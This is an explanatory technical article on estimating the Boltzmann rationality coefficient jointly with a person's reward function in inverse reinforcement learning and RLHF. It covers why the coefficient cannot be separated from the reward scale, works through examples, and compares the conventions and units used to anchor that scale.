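# Estimating a person's Boltzmann rationality coefficient together with their reward function

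## What is the rationality coefficient, and why would anyone estimate it?

The rationality coefficient, usually written β, measures how consistently a person's choices follow the value of their options. It belongs to the Boltzmann model, a formula long familiar in psychology and economics, under which people choose better options more often than worse ones but do not always choose the best. Machine learning researchers use the formula to infer what people want from what they do, a task called reward learning. When the evidence is behaviour, such as a person steering a robot arm, the task is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). When the evidence is answers to questions like "which of these two replies is better?", reward learning is one step of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to fit chatbots to people's preferences.

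### Reward, features and weights

A reward function gives every outcome a number, and a higher number stands for an outcome the person likes better. Learning a separate number for each outcome soon becomes impractical, so researchers often describe an outcome by a few measurable features and let each feature add to the reward in proportion. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, give the example of a book, with its number of pages and its number of positive reviews. If φ₁, φ₂ and so on are the features, and θ₁, θ₂ and so on are the reward weights, then

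R = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + …

and learning the reward means learning the weights. Where no useful features exist, each option can have a feature of its own, equal to 1 for that option and 0 for all others, and its weight is then simply its reward. With language models the features are numbers that the network computes from a prompt and a reply. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, count 4,096 of them for a model such as Mistral 7B.

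### The Boltzmann model

Under the Boltzmann model the probability that a person picks an option is proportional to exp(β × the option's reward). For a comparison of two options, A and B, this works out as

P(A over B) = exp(βR(A)) / (exp(βR(A)) + exp(βR(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B)))).

The odds of picking the better of two options depend only on the difference between their rewards. Each extra unit of difference multiplies those odds by e^β, which is about 2.7 when β = 1 and about 12 when β = 2.5. The table shows how often a person picks the better option at several values of β.

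| β | Better option ahead by 0.1 | Better option ahead by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 52% | 73% |
| 2.5 | 56% | 92% |
| 10 | 73% | over 99.9% |

At β = 0 the person ignores the reward and chooses at random. As β grows without limit, mistakes disappear and each choice becomes a hard constraint that no other available option had a higher reward. At β = 1, each extra unit of reward multiplies the odds of choosing an option by e. This value matters mainly because so many papers use it without mentioning it.

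The exponential form can be derived in two ways. The first assumes that the person perceives each option's value with a random error and picks whatever looks best. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) explains that if the errors follow a particular bell-like curve, the standard Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities have exactly the Boltzmann form. Economists call the result the multinomial logit model, and statisticians call the two-option case the Bradley–Terry model. In this derivation, β reflects the size of the rewards relative to the size of the errors. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the same formula by assuming that the person gets, on average, within some margin of the best reward. It then finds the distribution over choices that assumes nothing further about the person, which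 is the one with maximum entropy. A wider margin gives a smaller β.

Jeon and colleagues also show that the formula can describe many kinds of human behaviour, provided one can say what the person was choosing between. For example, someone who hits a robot's off switch has chosen the path that stops there over the path the robot was about to take. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies the formula to demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and stop commands.

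Demonstrations need one more idea, because an action in a sequential task matters for what it leads to as well as for what it brings at once. The action value Q(s, a) is the total reward a person can expect after taking action a in situation s and acting optimally from then on, with later rewards usually discounted. The Boltzmann model for actions puts Q in the place of the reward:

P(a in s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′)),

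where the sum runs over all actions a′ open to the person in s. Machine-learning researchers call this function a softmax. If three routes have action values of 10, 9 and 7, a person with β = 1 takes the best one 71% of the time and the worst 4% of the time. With β = 2.5 the best route gets 92%. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as the standard model of a demonstrator, meaning the person or system whose actions or answers are the data.

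The same β means slightly different things in other versions of the model. Jeon and colleagues treat a demonstration as a single choice among all possible paths, so β applies to the reward of the whole path. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, object that nobody can choose a whole path in advance when chance affects what happens next. They instead apply the softmax at each step, using "soft" action values that account for noisy choices at later steps.

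### An example, and four statistical terms

Suppose options differ in only two features, the true reward weights are θ = (0.6, 0.8), and the person chooses with β = 2.5. In one kind of question, the better option is one unit higher in feature 1 and the options are equal in feature 2. The reward gap is 0.6, so the person picks the better option with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2.5 × 0.6)) = 0.82. In the other kind, the better option is one unit higher in feature 2 and the options are equal in feature 1. The gap is 0.8, and the probability rises to 0.88. The person answers 100 questions of each kind and picks the better option 82 times in the first kind and 88 times in the second. A learner must estimate θ and β from these counts.

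The likelihood of a set of candidate values is the probability that the observed answers would have if those values were true. If p₁ and p₂ are the two probabilities of a better answer, the likelihood here is

p₁⁸² (1 − p₁)¹⁸ p₂⁸⁸ (1 − p₂)¹².

If the learner knows the true weights, only β is left to estimate. The natural logarithm of the likelihood is then −83.8 at β = 2.5, −101.3 at β = 1 and −108.7 at β = 5, so the answers are tens of millions of times more probable if β is 2.5 than if it is 1. The maximum-likelihood estimate, the value of β that makes the answers most probable, is about 2.5. If β is fixed and the weights are unknown, maximum-likelihood estimation amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between the options' features, as Liu and colleagues point out. When both are unknown, a larger β can make up for smaller weights, because the formula contains only the products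 βθ₁ and βθ₂.

Bayesian methods assign probabilities to a range of candidates. They start with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses how plausible each candidate is before seeing the data. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one, gives the posterior, which expresses how plausible each candidate is after seeing the data. Ramachandran and Amir applied this method to IRL in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). They suggested different reward priors for different tasks, for example a prior concentrated near zero for tasks where most situations bring negligible reward.

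### What reward learners usually do about β

Researchers usually do not estimate the rationality coefficient. Ghosal and colleagues reviewed earlier work and found that papers tend either to omit it or to use a fixed value, often a rule of thumb, for every kind of feedback.

Work on RLHF usually omits the coefficient, β. A textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), presents the Bradley–Terry formula without β as the canonical basis of a reward model, and Liu and colleagues write it the same way in their survey. Kaufmann and colleagues note that leaving β out sets it to 1. An influential early case is *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), in which people compared pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour. Its formula also had no β, but it included a 10% chance that the person answers at random. This allows for mistakes such as pressing the wrong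 key, which happen at the same rate however obvious the answer, whereas Boltzmann errors die out as the gap between the options widens.

In Bayesian IRL, the coefficient usually appears explicitly in the formula, and the designer chooses its value. Ramachandran and Amir described theirs as the degree of confidence in the expert's ability to choose well. Their diagram shows it as something to condition on, but they noted in a footnote that treating it as a plain parameter would be simpler. Nearly twenty years later, Bajgar and colleagues report that most current Bayesian methods still require the designer to specify β, and they suggest estimating it in future work. In their own experiments, they generated demonstrations from artificial experts with β = 2 in small grid worlds, 3 in a moon-landing game and 5 in a highway-driving simulator. They could give the learning algorithm the correct values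 because they had built the experts. Nobody can look up a human's β, which is why Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, call the usual assumption of a known β unrealistic.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), however, lists estimating the coefficient jointly with the weights as an established alternative to fixing it, and *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) fits reward and rationality parameters together from preference data.

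### Reasons to estimate it

The most direct reason to estimate β, the rationality coefficient, is to find out how far to trust a demonstrator. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a household robot carrying a cup. Its owner keeps pushing the arm down to bring the cup closer to the table, but the robot's designers left distance to the table out of its features. If β is fixed at a high value, the robot explains the pushes using the features it does have and learns a preference the owner never held. Bobu and colleagues instead keep a joint probability distribution over the feature weights and β. When no setting of the weights explains the pushes well, the probability shifts towards low values of β, and the robot changes its estimate of the weights less. They call β the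 robot's "situational confidence", because a low value may mean that a feature is missing rather than that the person was careless. They acknowledge that a flexible enough set of features can explain almost any single push, in which case the robot mistakes the effect of a missing feature for slight noise.

A second reason to estimate β is to weigh evidence from several sources, since β determines how much each answer counts in a Bayesian update. An answer from a source with β = 0 changes nothing because it is equally probable under every reward function, while a single answer from a source with a very large β can rule out half the candidates. The sources may be different kinds of feedback from one person. Ghosal and colleagues point out that demonstrating a task can be much harder than comparing two attempts at it, in which case a single β would fit the two poorly. The sources may also be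 different people. Freedman and colleagues describe a system that recommends research papers and can consult three professors, with coefficients of 0, 0.01 and 50. If application papers are worth 8 and theory papers 1, the second professor prefers the application paper only 52% of the time, and the third practically always. If advisers also charge different fees, a learner has to know their coefficients to decide whom to ask.

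A less reliable adviser can sometimes be more informative, though. Barnett and colleagues observe that a flawless judge's preference for A over B doesn't show how much better A is, whereas occasional mistakes show that the two are close. Estimating the gap from those mistakes requires knowing how error-prone the judge is in general, which again means knowing β.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use a separate β to weight each answer. They use a language model to rate how likely it is that a known bias, such as anchoring on a first impression, produced a given preference, and they lower β for the preferences that seem biased. They assign β by a formula instead of estimating it from the person's pattern of choices, so it measures the suspected quality of an answer.

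Estimating β also helps a robot predict how a person will move. The reward function describes the path the person would ideally take, and β indicates how widely they may stray from it. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, flew a small quadcopter around a walking person and had it update a probability distribution over roughly ten values of β at every time step. While the person headed straight for the expected goal, high values gained probability and the predicted path stayed narrow. When the person swerved around a coffee spill that was missing from the quadcopter's model, low values became more probable and the prediction widened, so the quadcopter left more room and kept the estimated risk of collision under 1%. The update also gave less weight to older observations, so the estimate of β could rise again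 once the person was walking predictably. This problem is easier than estimating β and the reward function together, because the quadcopter had its model of the person's reward before the flight and needed to infer only β.

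## Why can choices alone not separate the coefficient from the size of the reward?

If all of a person's reward weights double and β halves, the Boltzmann model predicts exactly the same choices, so a learner can't distinguish the two cases however many choices it observes. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it. The product of β and the reward weights is identifiable from choices, but neither factor is identifiable on its own.

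### The proof for comparisons

Let d be the list of differences between the features of option A and those of option B. For a linear reward, R(A) − R(B) equals θ·d, which is shorthand for multiplying each weight by its feature difference and adding up the results. The Boltzmann formula becomes

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βθ·d)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u·d)), with u = βθ.

The coefficient β and the weights θ affect the choice probabilities only through their product, the scaled weights u = βθ. Dividing β by any positive number c and multiplying θ by c leaves u unchanged, so every possible answer keeps its probability and every possible data set keeps its likelihood. The same holds for choices among three or more options, and for options without features, where each reward is itself a weight. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* allowed for a fixed share of random answers, but this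 doesn't separate β from θ, because it only mixes a constant into a probability that still depends on u alone.

In the two-feature example, the true values were θ = (0.6, 0.8) and β = 2.5, so the scaled weights were u = βθ = (1.5, 2). A person with β = 1 and weights (1.5, 2) has the same scaled weights, and so does a person with β = 10 and weights (0.15, 0.2). All three give the observed answers the same log-likelihood, −83.8. When the weights were fixed at their true values, β = 1 gave a log-likelihood of only −101.3, because the weights could not grow to make up for the smaller β.

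Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, describe the same ambiguity for two players in a competitive game. They measure noise by a temperature, which is 1/β, and observe that a careful player in a low-stakes game behaves like an erratic player in a high-stakes one. In the random-error derivation of the Boltzmann model, this happens because choices depend only on how large the rewards are relative to the person's errors.

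### A flat direction in the likelihood

The exchange also constrains the slopes of the likelihood. Let L be the log-likelihood. Since L depends on β and θ only through u, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂θⱼ = β · ∂L/∂uⱼ and ∂L/∂β = Σ θⱼ · ∂L/∂uⱼ,

where the sum runs over the features. Multiplying the equation for β by β, and then replacing each β · ∂L/∂uⱼ by ∂L/∂θⱼ, leads to

β · ∂L/∂β = θ · ∂L/∂θ.

The left side is the rate at which L changes as β grows in percentage terms, and the right side is its rate of change as all the weights grow by the same percentage. In the two-feature example, both sides equal 25.7 at β = 2 and θ = (0.3, 0.4). The two rates agree at every point, including points far from the best fit, so the data give no information about β that is separate from the overall size of the weights.

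The identity also follows from formulas that Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, derived for IRLEED, a method that learns from several demonstrators of differing skill. For a single demonstrator with an unbiased view of the reward, their gradient for the weights θ is β times the difference found by subtracting the model's predicted feature totals from the demonstrator's. Their gradient for β is θ times the same difference. They also note that weights other than the true ones also maximise their likelihood.

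The usual way to judge an estimate's precision breaks down here. The information matrix records how sharply the log-likelihood is expected to curve around the true values, and in large samples its inverse gives the variances of the maximum-likelihood estimates. For the 200 answers in the example, the matrix is

| | β | θ₁ | θ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | 12.1 | 22.4 | 21.0 |
| θ₁ | 22.4 | 93.2 | 0 |
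| θ₂ | 21.0 | 0 | 65.6 |

In the direction (−2.5, 0.6, 0.8), β shrinks while the weights grow in proportion. Multiplying the matrix by this direction gives zero in every row, apart from rounding, so the matrix is singular. This means it has no inverse, and the formula gives no standard error for β. A million answers in the same proportions would multiply every entry by 5,000, but the matrix would still be singular. If the learner knew the weights, only the top-left entry would matter, and 200 answers would give β a standard error of about 0.29.

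The best fits therefore form a curve. The observed frequencies of 82% and 88% correspond to scaled weights of 1.52 and 1.99, and every pair of β and θ with βθ = (1.52, 1.99) fits equally well. The curve runs from a tiny β with huge weights to a huge β with tiny weights, and it is a straight line when the logarithm of β is plotted against the logarithm of the weights' size. If a fitting program reports a single point on this curve, its starting values or settings determined which one.

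### Tasks with several steps

In a sequential task, the action values are usually not a weighted sum of features, because the best later action can change when the weights change. They still scale with the reward, though. The optimal action values are the only solution of the Bellman equation,

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′)],

where s′ is the situation that follows, E is the average over what chance may bring, the maximum runs over the next actions a′, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. If every reward grows by a positive factor c, then cQ solves the new equation, since the largest of several numbers multiplied by c is c times the largest. The Boltzmann model uses only βQ, and (β/c)(cQ) = βQ. Three routes worth 10, 9 and 7 to a person with β = 1 are indistinguishable from routes worth 100, 90 and 70 to a person with β = 0.1. The exchange is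 exact in every situation, and the gradient identity holds wherever the action values vary smoothly with the weights.

### Soft values and the weight on entropy

Soft values account for noisy later choices by adding a bonus for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a choice is. Entropy is 0 for a choice with a certain outcome and ln 2, about 0.69, for an even choice between two actions. With π(a in s) for the probability of action a, the soft value of a situation is

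V(s) = E[Q(s, a) − (1/β) log π(a in s)] = (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(s, a)).

Beliaev and Pedarsani use the right-hand form. Multiplying the rewards by c and dividing β by c also multiplies 1/β, and therefore the entropy bonus, by c. V then becomes cV, so the exchange is again exact.

Ghosal and colleagues print a different formula, V(s) = E[Q(s, a) − log π(a in s)], although their choice probabilities still use exp(βQ). Their formula gives the entropy bonus a weight of 1 whatever β is. The two versions agree at β = 1. At any other value, the bonus no longer grows with the rewards, so trading β against the size of the rewards no longer leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.

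For example, a person at a fork can enter a corridor with one exit or a hall with two. Every path brings the same total reward, and there is no discounting. The hall's only possible advantage is the entropy of the choice between its exits.

| Values used in the model | Extra value of the hall | Odds of choosing the hall, β = 1 | Odds, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Soft, entropy weight 1/β | (ln 2)/β | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
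| Soft, entropy weight 1 | ln 2 | 2 to 1 | 8 to 1 |

With optimal values, or with the weight 1/β, the odds at the fork carry no information about β. With a weight of 1, the odds are 2 to the power β, so a learner who trusted the formula could infer β from the person's behaviour without knowing the scale of the reward. More generally, given the scaled weights, β would determine how strongly people favour situations in which their later choices are unpredictable. The form of the equation would then identify β in many multi-step tasks, but never in one-step choices, which have no later entropy.

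Such an estimate is hard to trust because it implicitly assumes that one unit of entropy is worth exactly one unit of reward. Nobody has measured this exchange rate, and it depends on the units of reward. Recording the same rewards in cents instead of euros would change the predicted behaviour even if β shrank a hundredfold to compensate. The printed formula is also hard to justify as a model of a person. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) explain in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that someone who maximises reward plus entropy with a weight of α chooses by a softmax with β = 1/α, so a weight of 1 implies β = 1. The missing factor may just be a notational slip, and Ghosal and colleagues do not use the formula to find β, which they estimate from feedback on rewards they already know.

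Even if the formula were right, choices could identify β only if the reward function were restricted. Suppose people choose the hall with odds of 8 to 1. A β of 3 explains this if the hall has no appeal of its own, but so does a β of 1 if the hall has a pleasant view worth 1.39. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove more generally that, for soft values with a known entropy weight, some reward function produces the observed behaviour whatever value one assigns to each situation. Their construction also works with the unweighted bonus and any positive β. If the reward can take any value for every situation and action, it can therefore offset a change in β. To make β identifiable, one would have to rule out some rewards, such as one for the view.

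Economists face a similar problem with the discount factor, which they often assume is known. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that certain restrictions on the rewards can identify it, provided people's expectations match how the world behaves. The resulting estimate is as credible as those restrictions. A researcher may have independent grounds for the restrictions used to identify the discount factor, but there is little reason to assume a fixed weight on entropy.

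### Scale and the other ambiguities

Behaviour leaves more than the scale of a reward function undetermined. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly which changes to a reward function leave a Boltzmann demonstrator's behaviour the same when β, the discount factor and how the environment works are all known. They find two kinds of change, which can be combined.

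Potential shaping, for example, assigns a number Φ(s) to each situation s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. A commuter might gain 5 points on reaching a station and lose 5 on leaving it. Shaping lowers the value of every action in s by Φ(s). Choice probabilities depend only on the differences between the actions' values, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains, so they stay the same.

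The other, which Skalse and Abate call S′-redistribution, moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's expected reward. A ticket that pays 10 half the time and nothing otherwise is equivalent, in this sense, to one that always pays 5.

With a known β, doubling the reward would make the person's choices more consistent, so the choices would reveal the change. But when β is also unknown, the same choices could come from the original reward or from a doubled reward with half the β. Cao and colleagues give a way to count how many numbers the choices leave undetermined. With 10 situations and 4 actions in each, a reward function consists of 40 numbers. The choice probabilities supply only 30 independent numbers, because they must add up to 1 in each situation. That leaves 10 numbers undetermined, one for each situation, and an unknown β adds an eleventh.

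Adding the same number to the rewards of both options in a comparison does not affect choices, because only the difference matters. In a task that never ends, adding a constant to every step's reward is a form of potential shaping and also leaves choices unchanged. But when people can influence how long a task lasts, adding a positive constant to each step rewards them for taking longer. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of how people travel, treats constant shifts as harmless only when the length of an episode is fixed or otherwise controlled.

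These additive ambiguities need different remedies from the scale ambiguity. Setting one option's reward to zero removes a free constant but doesn't fix the scale, because that reward stays at zero when all the rewards are multiplied by 10. Fixing β removes the scale ambiguity but not potential shaping. Describing the reward by a few weighted features often rules out shaping, because no choice of weights can reproduce it. Such a description doesn't rule out scaling unless it also limits the size of the weights, since for any positive c, the weights cθ are as good as θ. The two problems are easy to confuse because a model can remove the scale ambiguity by assumption. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that expert behaviour identifies the reward up to a potential, but its model has already set the noise to a standard size, which fixes the scale.

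### What survives

A learner often does not need to know the scale of the reward. Multiplying every reward by a positive factor c multiplies the expected total reward of every policy (a rule for choosing actions) by c, so the ranking of policies does not change. The ratios between weights stay the same too. In the two-feature example, feature 2 matters a third more than feature 1 whether the weights are (0.6, 0.8) or (6, 8). The scaled weights are also enough to predict the same person's choices, as long as the person remains equally consistent.

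Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies in the same way in the original environment exactly when they differ by some combination of potential shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling. Unlimited data on Boltzmann-rational choices leaves these same changes undetermined when β is unknown. A learner that assumes the wrong β will therefore still recover the right ranking, provided that the data are unlimited and the rest of the model is correct. The result holds for both optimal and soft values. They also prove that a wrong β, or the equivalent wrong entropy weight, is the only error in these models of behaviour that is guaranteed not to change the ranking. With limited data, a wrong β can cause serious errors because it changes how much weight the learner gives each choice.

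Virk and colleagues observed the rescaling in simulated games. They set the total length of the reward weights to 1 and the players' temperature to 2, then fitted the weights to 10,000 samples while assuming a temperature of 1 or 4. The errors in the weights were 0.50 and 1.04. Weights of half and twice the right size would have produced errors of 0.5 and 1, so nearly all of the error came from the scale. In another test, they estimated the temperature while assuming a wrong length for the weights, from a tenth of the true length to ten times it. The estimated temperature changed in proportion to the assumed length, while the error in the weights' direction stayed low.

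Scaling is also harmless in a new environment, because multiplying a reward by 10 never reverses a ranking. The other ambiguities can lead to wrong choices there. If the tickets in the earlier example start to win 90% of the time, the one that pays 10 is worth 9 on average and the one that always pays 5 stays at 5, although we could not tell them apart from the old behaviour. Skalse and Abate prove that no amount of data from the original environment can guarantee the right optimal policy once the environment's workings change, even slightly. A change in the discount factor has the same effect in any task where actions influence what happens next.

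The guarantee about rankings also assumes exponential discounting, in which each further step of delay shrinks a reward by the same factor. People often discount hyperbolically instead, giving a reward t steps away a weight such as 1/(1 + t), and their preferences can then reverse as time passes. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of buying a gym membership, with a reward of −1, then exercising, with a reward of −16, and then receiving a benefit worth 30. At the start, the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so buying the membership looks worthwhile. Once the person has bought it, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, and going home looks better. The paper proves that for people who discount in such ways, behaviour generally does not contain enough information to identify even the correct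 optimal policy, and knowing β would not solve this problem.

Decisions that depend on the absolute size of the reward require knowing its scale. A robot deciding whether a better result is worth a fee of 2 has to know how many units of reward the improvement brings. Comparing people also requires the scale. If one person's scaled weights are twice another's, the first may care twice as much or may have a rationality coefficient twice as large, and their choices fit both explanations equally well.

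## What can fix the reward scale, and what does the coefficient then mean?

A learner needs an anchor, an additional piece of information about the size of the reward, to separate the scaled weights u into β and θ. Some anchors are conventions, such as setting the length of θ to one, which makes β equal to the length of u. Others are known units, such as a payment in dollars whose value the researcher takes as given. Both kinds determine a value for β, but only a known unit relates that value to something outside the model.

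A theory of rational choice can't replace an anchor for the reward scale. In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) derives the Boltzmann formula from axioms about consistent choice, such as the axiom that the odds between two actions should not depend on which other actions are available. The axioms imply that some positive β exists but don't determine its value. Pitis concludes that any claim about the right temperature is "vacuous without fixing the reward scale".

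### Conventions

A common convention gives the weights a Euclidean length of one, so that θ₁² + θ₂² + … = 1. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) uses this convention, and its formulation assumes a teacher who makes no mistakes. Fixing the length loses no information in that case, because error-free answers reveal only the direction of the weights.

*Model Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Structural Risk Minimization* (2023) makes the weights sum to one. Without a constraint, its program could return a reward of zero everywhere, because weights that are all zero also solve its fitting equation. The constraint is a unit simplex, which in the usual sense also forbids negative weights. Forbidding them does more than set the scale, because it assumes that the person likes more of every feature. Researchers who want to allow dislikes can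 make the absolute values of the weights sum to one instead. Some Bayesian methods build a sum of one into the reward prior.

One can also set β to 1, so that the fitted weights include the scale. Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, describes this as common practice in choice modelling, a field of economics and transport research that estimates what people value from their choices. He warns that the scale still exists even though the data cannot identify it, and that this matters when someone applies the fitted model in a specific context. For instance, if people answer a survey calmly and later choose in a hurry, the weights fitted to the survey will overstate how consistent their later choices are.

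RLHF mostly follows the same convention without stating it. When annotators make more mistakes, the learned reward therefore has smaller differences in reward between replies. The developer then trains the chatbot to increase this reward, with a penalty that keeps it close to the original model. Pitis points out that only the ratio between the reward's scale and the penalty's strength affects the outcome, so developers gain nothing by tuning both. Tuning the penalty also compensates for the annotators' unknown β without estimating it.

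For the person who answered 200 questions in the two-feature example, the best-fitting scaled weights were u = (1.52, 1.99). Each convention uses a different measure of the size of u. That size is β, and dividing u by β gives the reward weights.

| Anchor | β | Weights | β if feature 2 comes in half-size units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length is 1 | 2.50 | (0.61, 0.79) | about 1.8 |
| Absolute weights sum to 1 | 3.51 | (0.43, 0.57) | about 2.5 |
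| Largest absolute weight is 1 | 1.99 | (0.76, 1) | 1.52 |
| A unit of feature 1 is a dollar | 1.52 per dollar | (1, 1.31) | 1.52 per dollar |

All four rows predict the same probabilities of choosing the better option, 82% and 88%. Each of the three conventional values of β can be read as the log-odds of choosing the better option in a particular question. For 3.51, that option is one unit better in both features, and the person would pick it 97% of the time. For 1.99, it is one unit better in the feature that matters most. For 2.50, it is better by a step of length one in the mix of features the person values most. Anyone who already knows u learns nothing about the person from these values. The last value equals the example's true β of 2.5 only because the true weights, (0.6, 0.8), have a length of one.

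### When two values of β can be compared

Suppose that feature 2 is a duration and the researcher switches from hours to half-hours. A difference of one hour now counts as two units, so the scaled weight per unit halves and u becomes (1.52, 0.995). The person's answers don't change, but under the unit-length convention β drops from 2.50 to about 1.8. If the largest weight is set to one instead, β drops to 1.52, because feature 1 now has the largest weight. With the dollar anchor, β stays at 1.52 per dollar, and each half-hour is worth half as many dollars as an hour.

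Researchers therefore have to put the features on a common scale before they apply a convention about the weights. For example, they can divide each feature by its standard deviation among the options or by the difference between its best and worst values. This removes the arbitrary units but makes β depend on the options. If the options in one study vary twice as widely in every feature as those in another, dividing by the standard deviation makes every weight twice as large in the first study, and the same person gets twice the β. To compare β between the two studies, researchers have to divide each feature by the same fixed number in both.

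When options have no features and each has its own reward, the researcher must also choose a zero point. Rewards of 10, 9 and 7 give the same choice probabilities as rewards of 3, 2 and 0. But if the person's β is 1 on these scales, shrinking each list to unit Euclidean length raises β to 15.2 for the first list and 3.6 for the second, because those are the lists' original lengths. Subtracting the average reward first, or shifting all the rewards so that the lowest is zero, makes the two lists identical and so gives the same β.

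The length of u also depends on the number of features. If further questions showed that the person in the example also cares about a third feature, with a scaled weight of 2, the length of u would rise from 2.50 to 3.2, even though their answers to the original questions would be as consistent as before.

Two reported values of β are comparable if they come from the same version of the Boltzmann model, with the same features in the same units and the same rule for the size of the reward. Ghosal and colleagues meet these conditions within their own experiments. Their reward functions consist of four numbers, one for each colour of tile in a grid, and always have unit length, so readers can compare the coefficients of two people who gave the same kind of feedback. The artificial experts of Bajgar and colleagues have coefficients of 2 in the grid worlds and 5 in the driving simulator, but this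 does not show that the drivers were more rational, because a unit of reward may not mean the same thing in the two settings. Converting β from one convention to another requires knowing the scale of the reward. If a study reports its weights, a reader can multiply them by β to recover u, then apply the same convention to every study.

Researchers who simulate people can choose the noise, which gives them another way to make tasks comparable. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) rescales the true reward in each environment until the average preference probability is 0.9, because total rewards differ greatly between environments. This equalises the error rate, but the implied β depends on which pairs the simulated person judges. Suppose the true weights are (0.6, 0.8) and equal numbers of questions ask about a one-unit difference in each feature. Choosing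 the better option with an average probability of 0.9 then requires a β of about 3.2. Half-unit differences would require a β of about 6.4.

### Why a bound is not enough

Many methods only limit how large the reward can be. When the preferences contain no errors, *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* searches for weights between −1 and 1 that fit the preferences, then rescales the weights so that their absolute values sum to one. Only the rescaling fixes the scale, because the bounds allow many scales.

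In the two-feature example, weights inside such a box can reproduce u = (1.52, 1.99) equally well with any β of at least 1.99. At β = 1.99 the weights are (0.76, 1), on the edge of the box. At β = 10 they are (0.15, 0.20), and at β = 100 they are a tenth of that. The box excludes the part of the curve of best fits where β is small and the weights are huge, but it sets no upper limit on β. If we added one, every value of β between the two limits would still fit equally well.

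A box can also distort the weights if the researcher fixes β at too low a value. With β = 1, the best weights are (1.52, 1.99), which lie outside the box. The best pair inside it is (1, 1). That pair predicts 73% for both kinds of question and makes the two features look equally important, although feature 2 matters about a third more.

### A known unit

If a unit of feature 1 is a dollar, β in the example is 1.52 per dollar. Each extra dollar multiplies the person's odds of choosing an option by about 4.6, and a unit of feature 2 is worth $1.31. Under the random-error derivation, the difference the person perceives between two options varies around the true difference with a standard deviation of 1.81/β, which is $1.19 here.

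Choice modellers routinely use money this way, though mostly to learn the weights. *The random parameters (or mixed) logit model*, a software tutorial, fits a Boltzmann model to choices between train journeys and divides every coefficient by the coefficient on price. An hour of travel comes out at about 26 euros, a change of trains at 5 and a more comfortable class at 14. Each fitted coefficient is β times a weight, so β cancels from the values in euros. The price coefficient is itself β per euro, if a euro counts as one unit of reward.

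*utility models*, a page of software documentation, describes the two normalisations. One can divide the utility equation by the size of the random error, which gives coefficients in units with only relative meaning, or by the price coefficient, which gives willingness to pay in money. Choice Modelling Academy's *Working in willingness-to-pay (WTP) space* (2025) explains that the two forms are mathematically equivalent as long as everyone shares the same fixed coefficients. The monetary form has the advantage of giving standard errors for the monetary values directly.

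Even in real units, β depends on both a person's care or skill and how much they value the unit. A β per dollar measures how consistently a person chooses per dollar, so it falls if they become more careless or if a dollar comes to matter less to them. Across many people, coefficients on different attributes can rise together because some people choose more consistently, or because those who care about speed also tend to care about comfort. Hess and Train (2017) treat differences in scale as one form of correlation among coefficients, and warn that a model that allows only for differences in scale will absorb the other correlations into its scale estimate.

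Points in an experiment can serve as the unit of reward if the researcher tells people which reward to pursue. Ghosal and colleagues call this a calibration reward and fit β to the feedback that people give on it. Using that β to learn a person's own, unknown reward requires assuming that one unit of the unknown reward matters as much to the person as one unit of the calibration reward. Ghosal and colleagues give both kinds of reward unit length, so the scale of the person's own reward is still set by convention.

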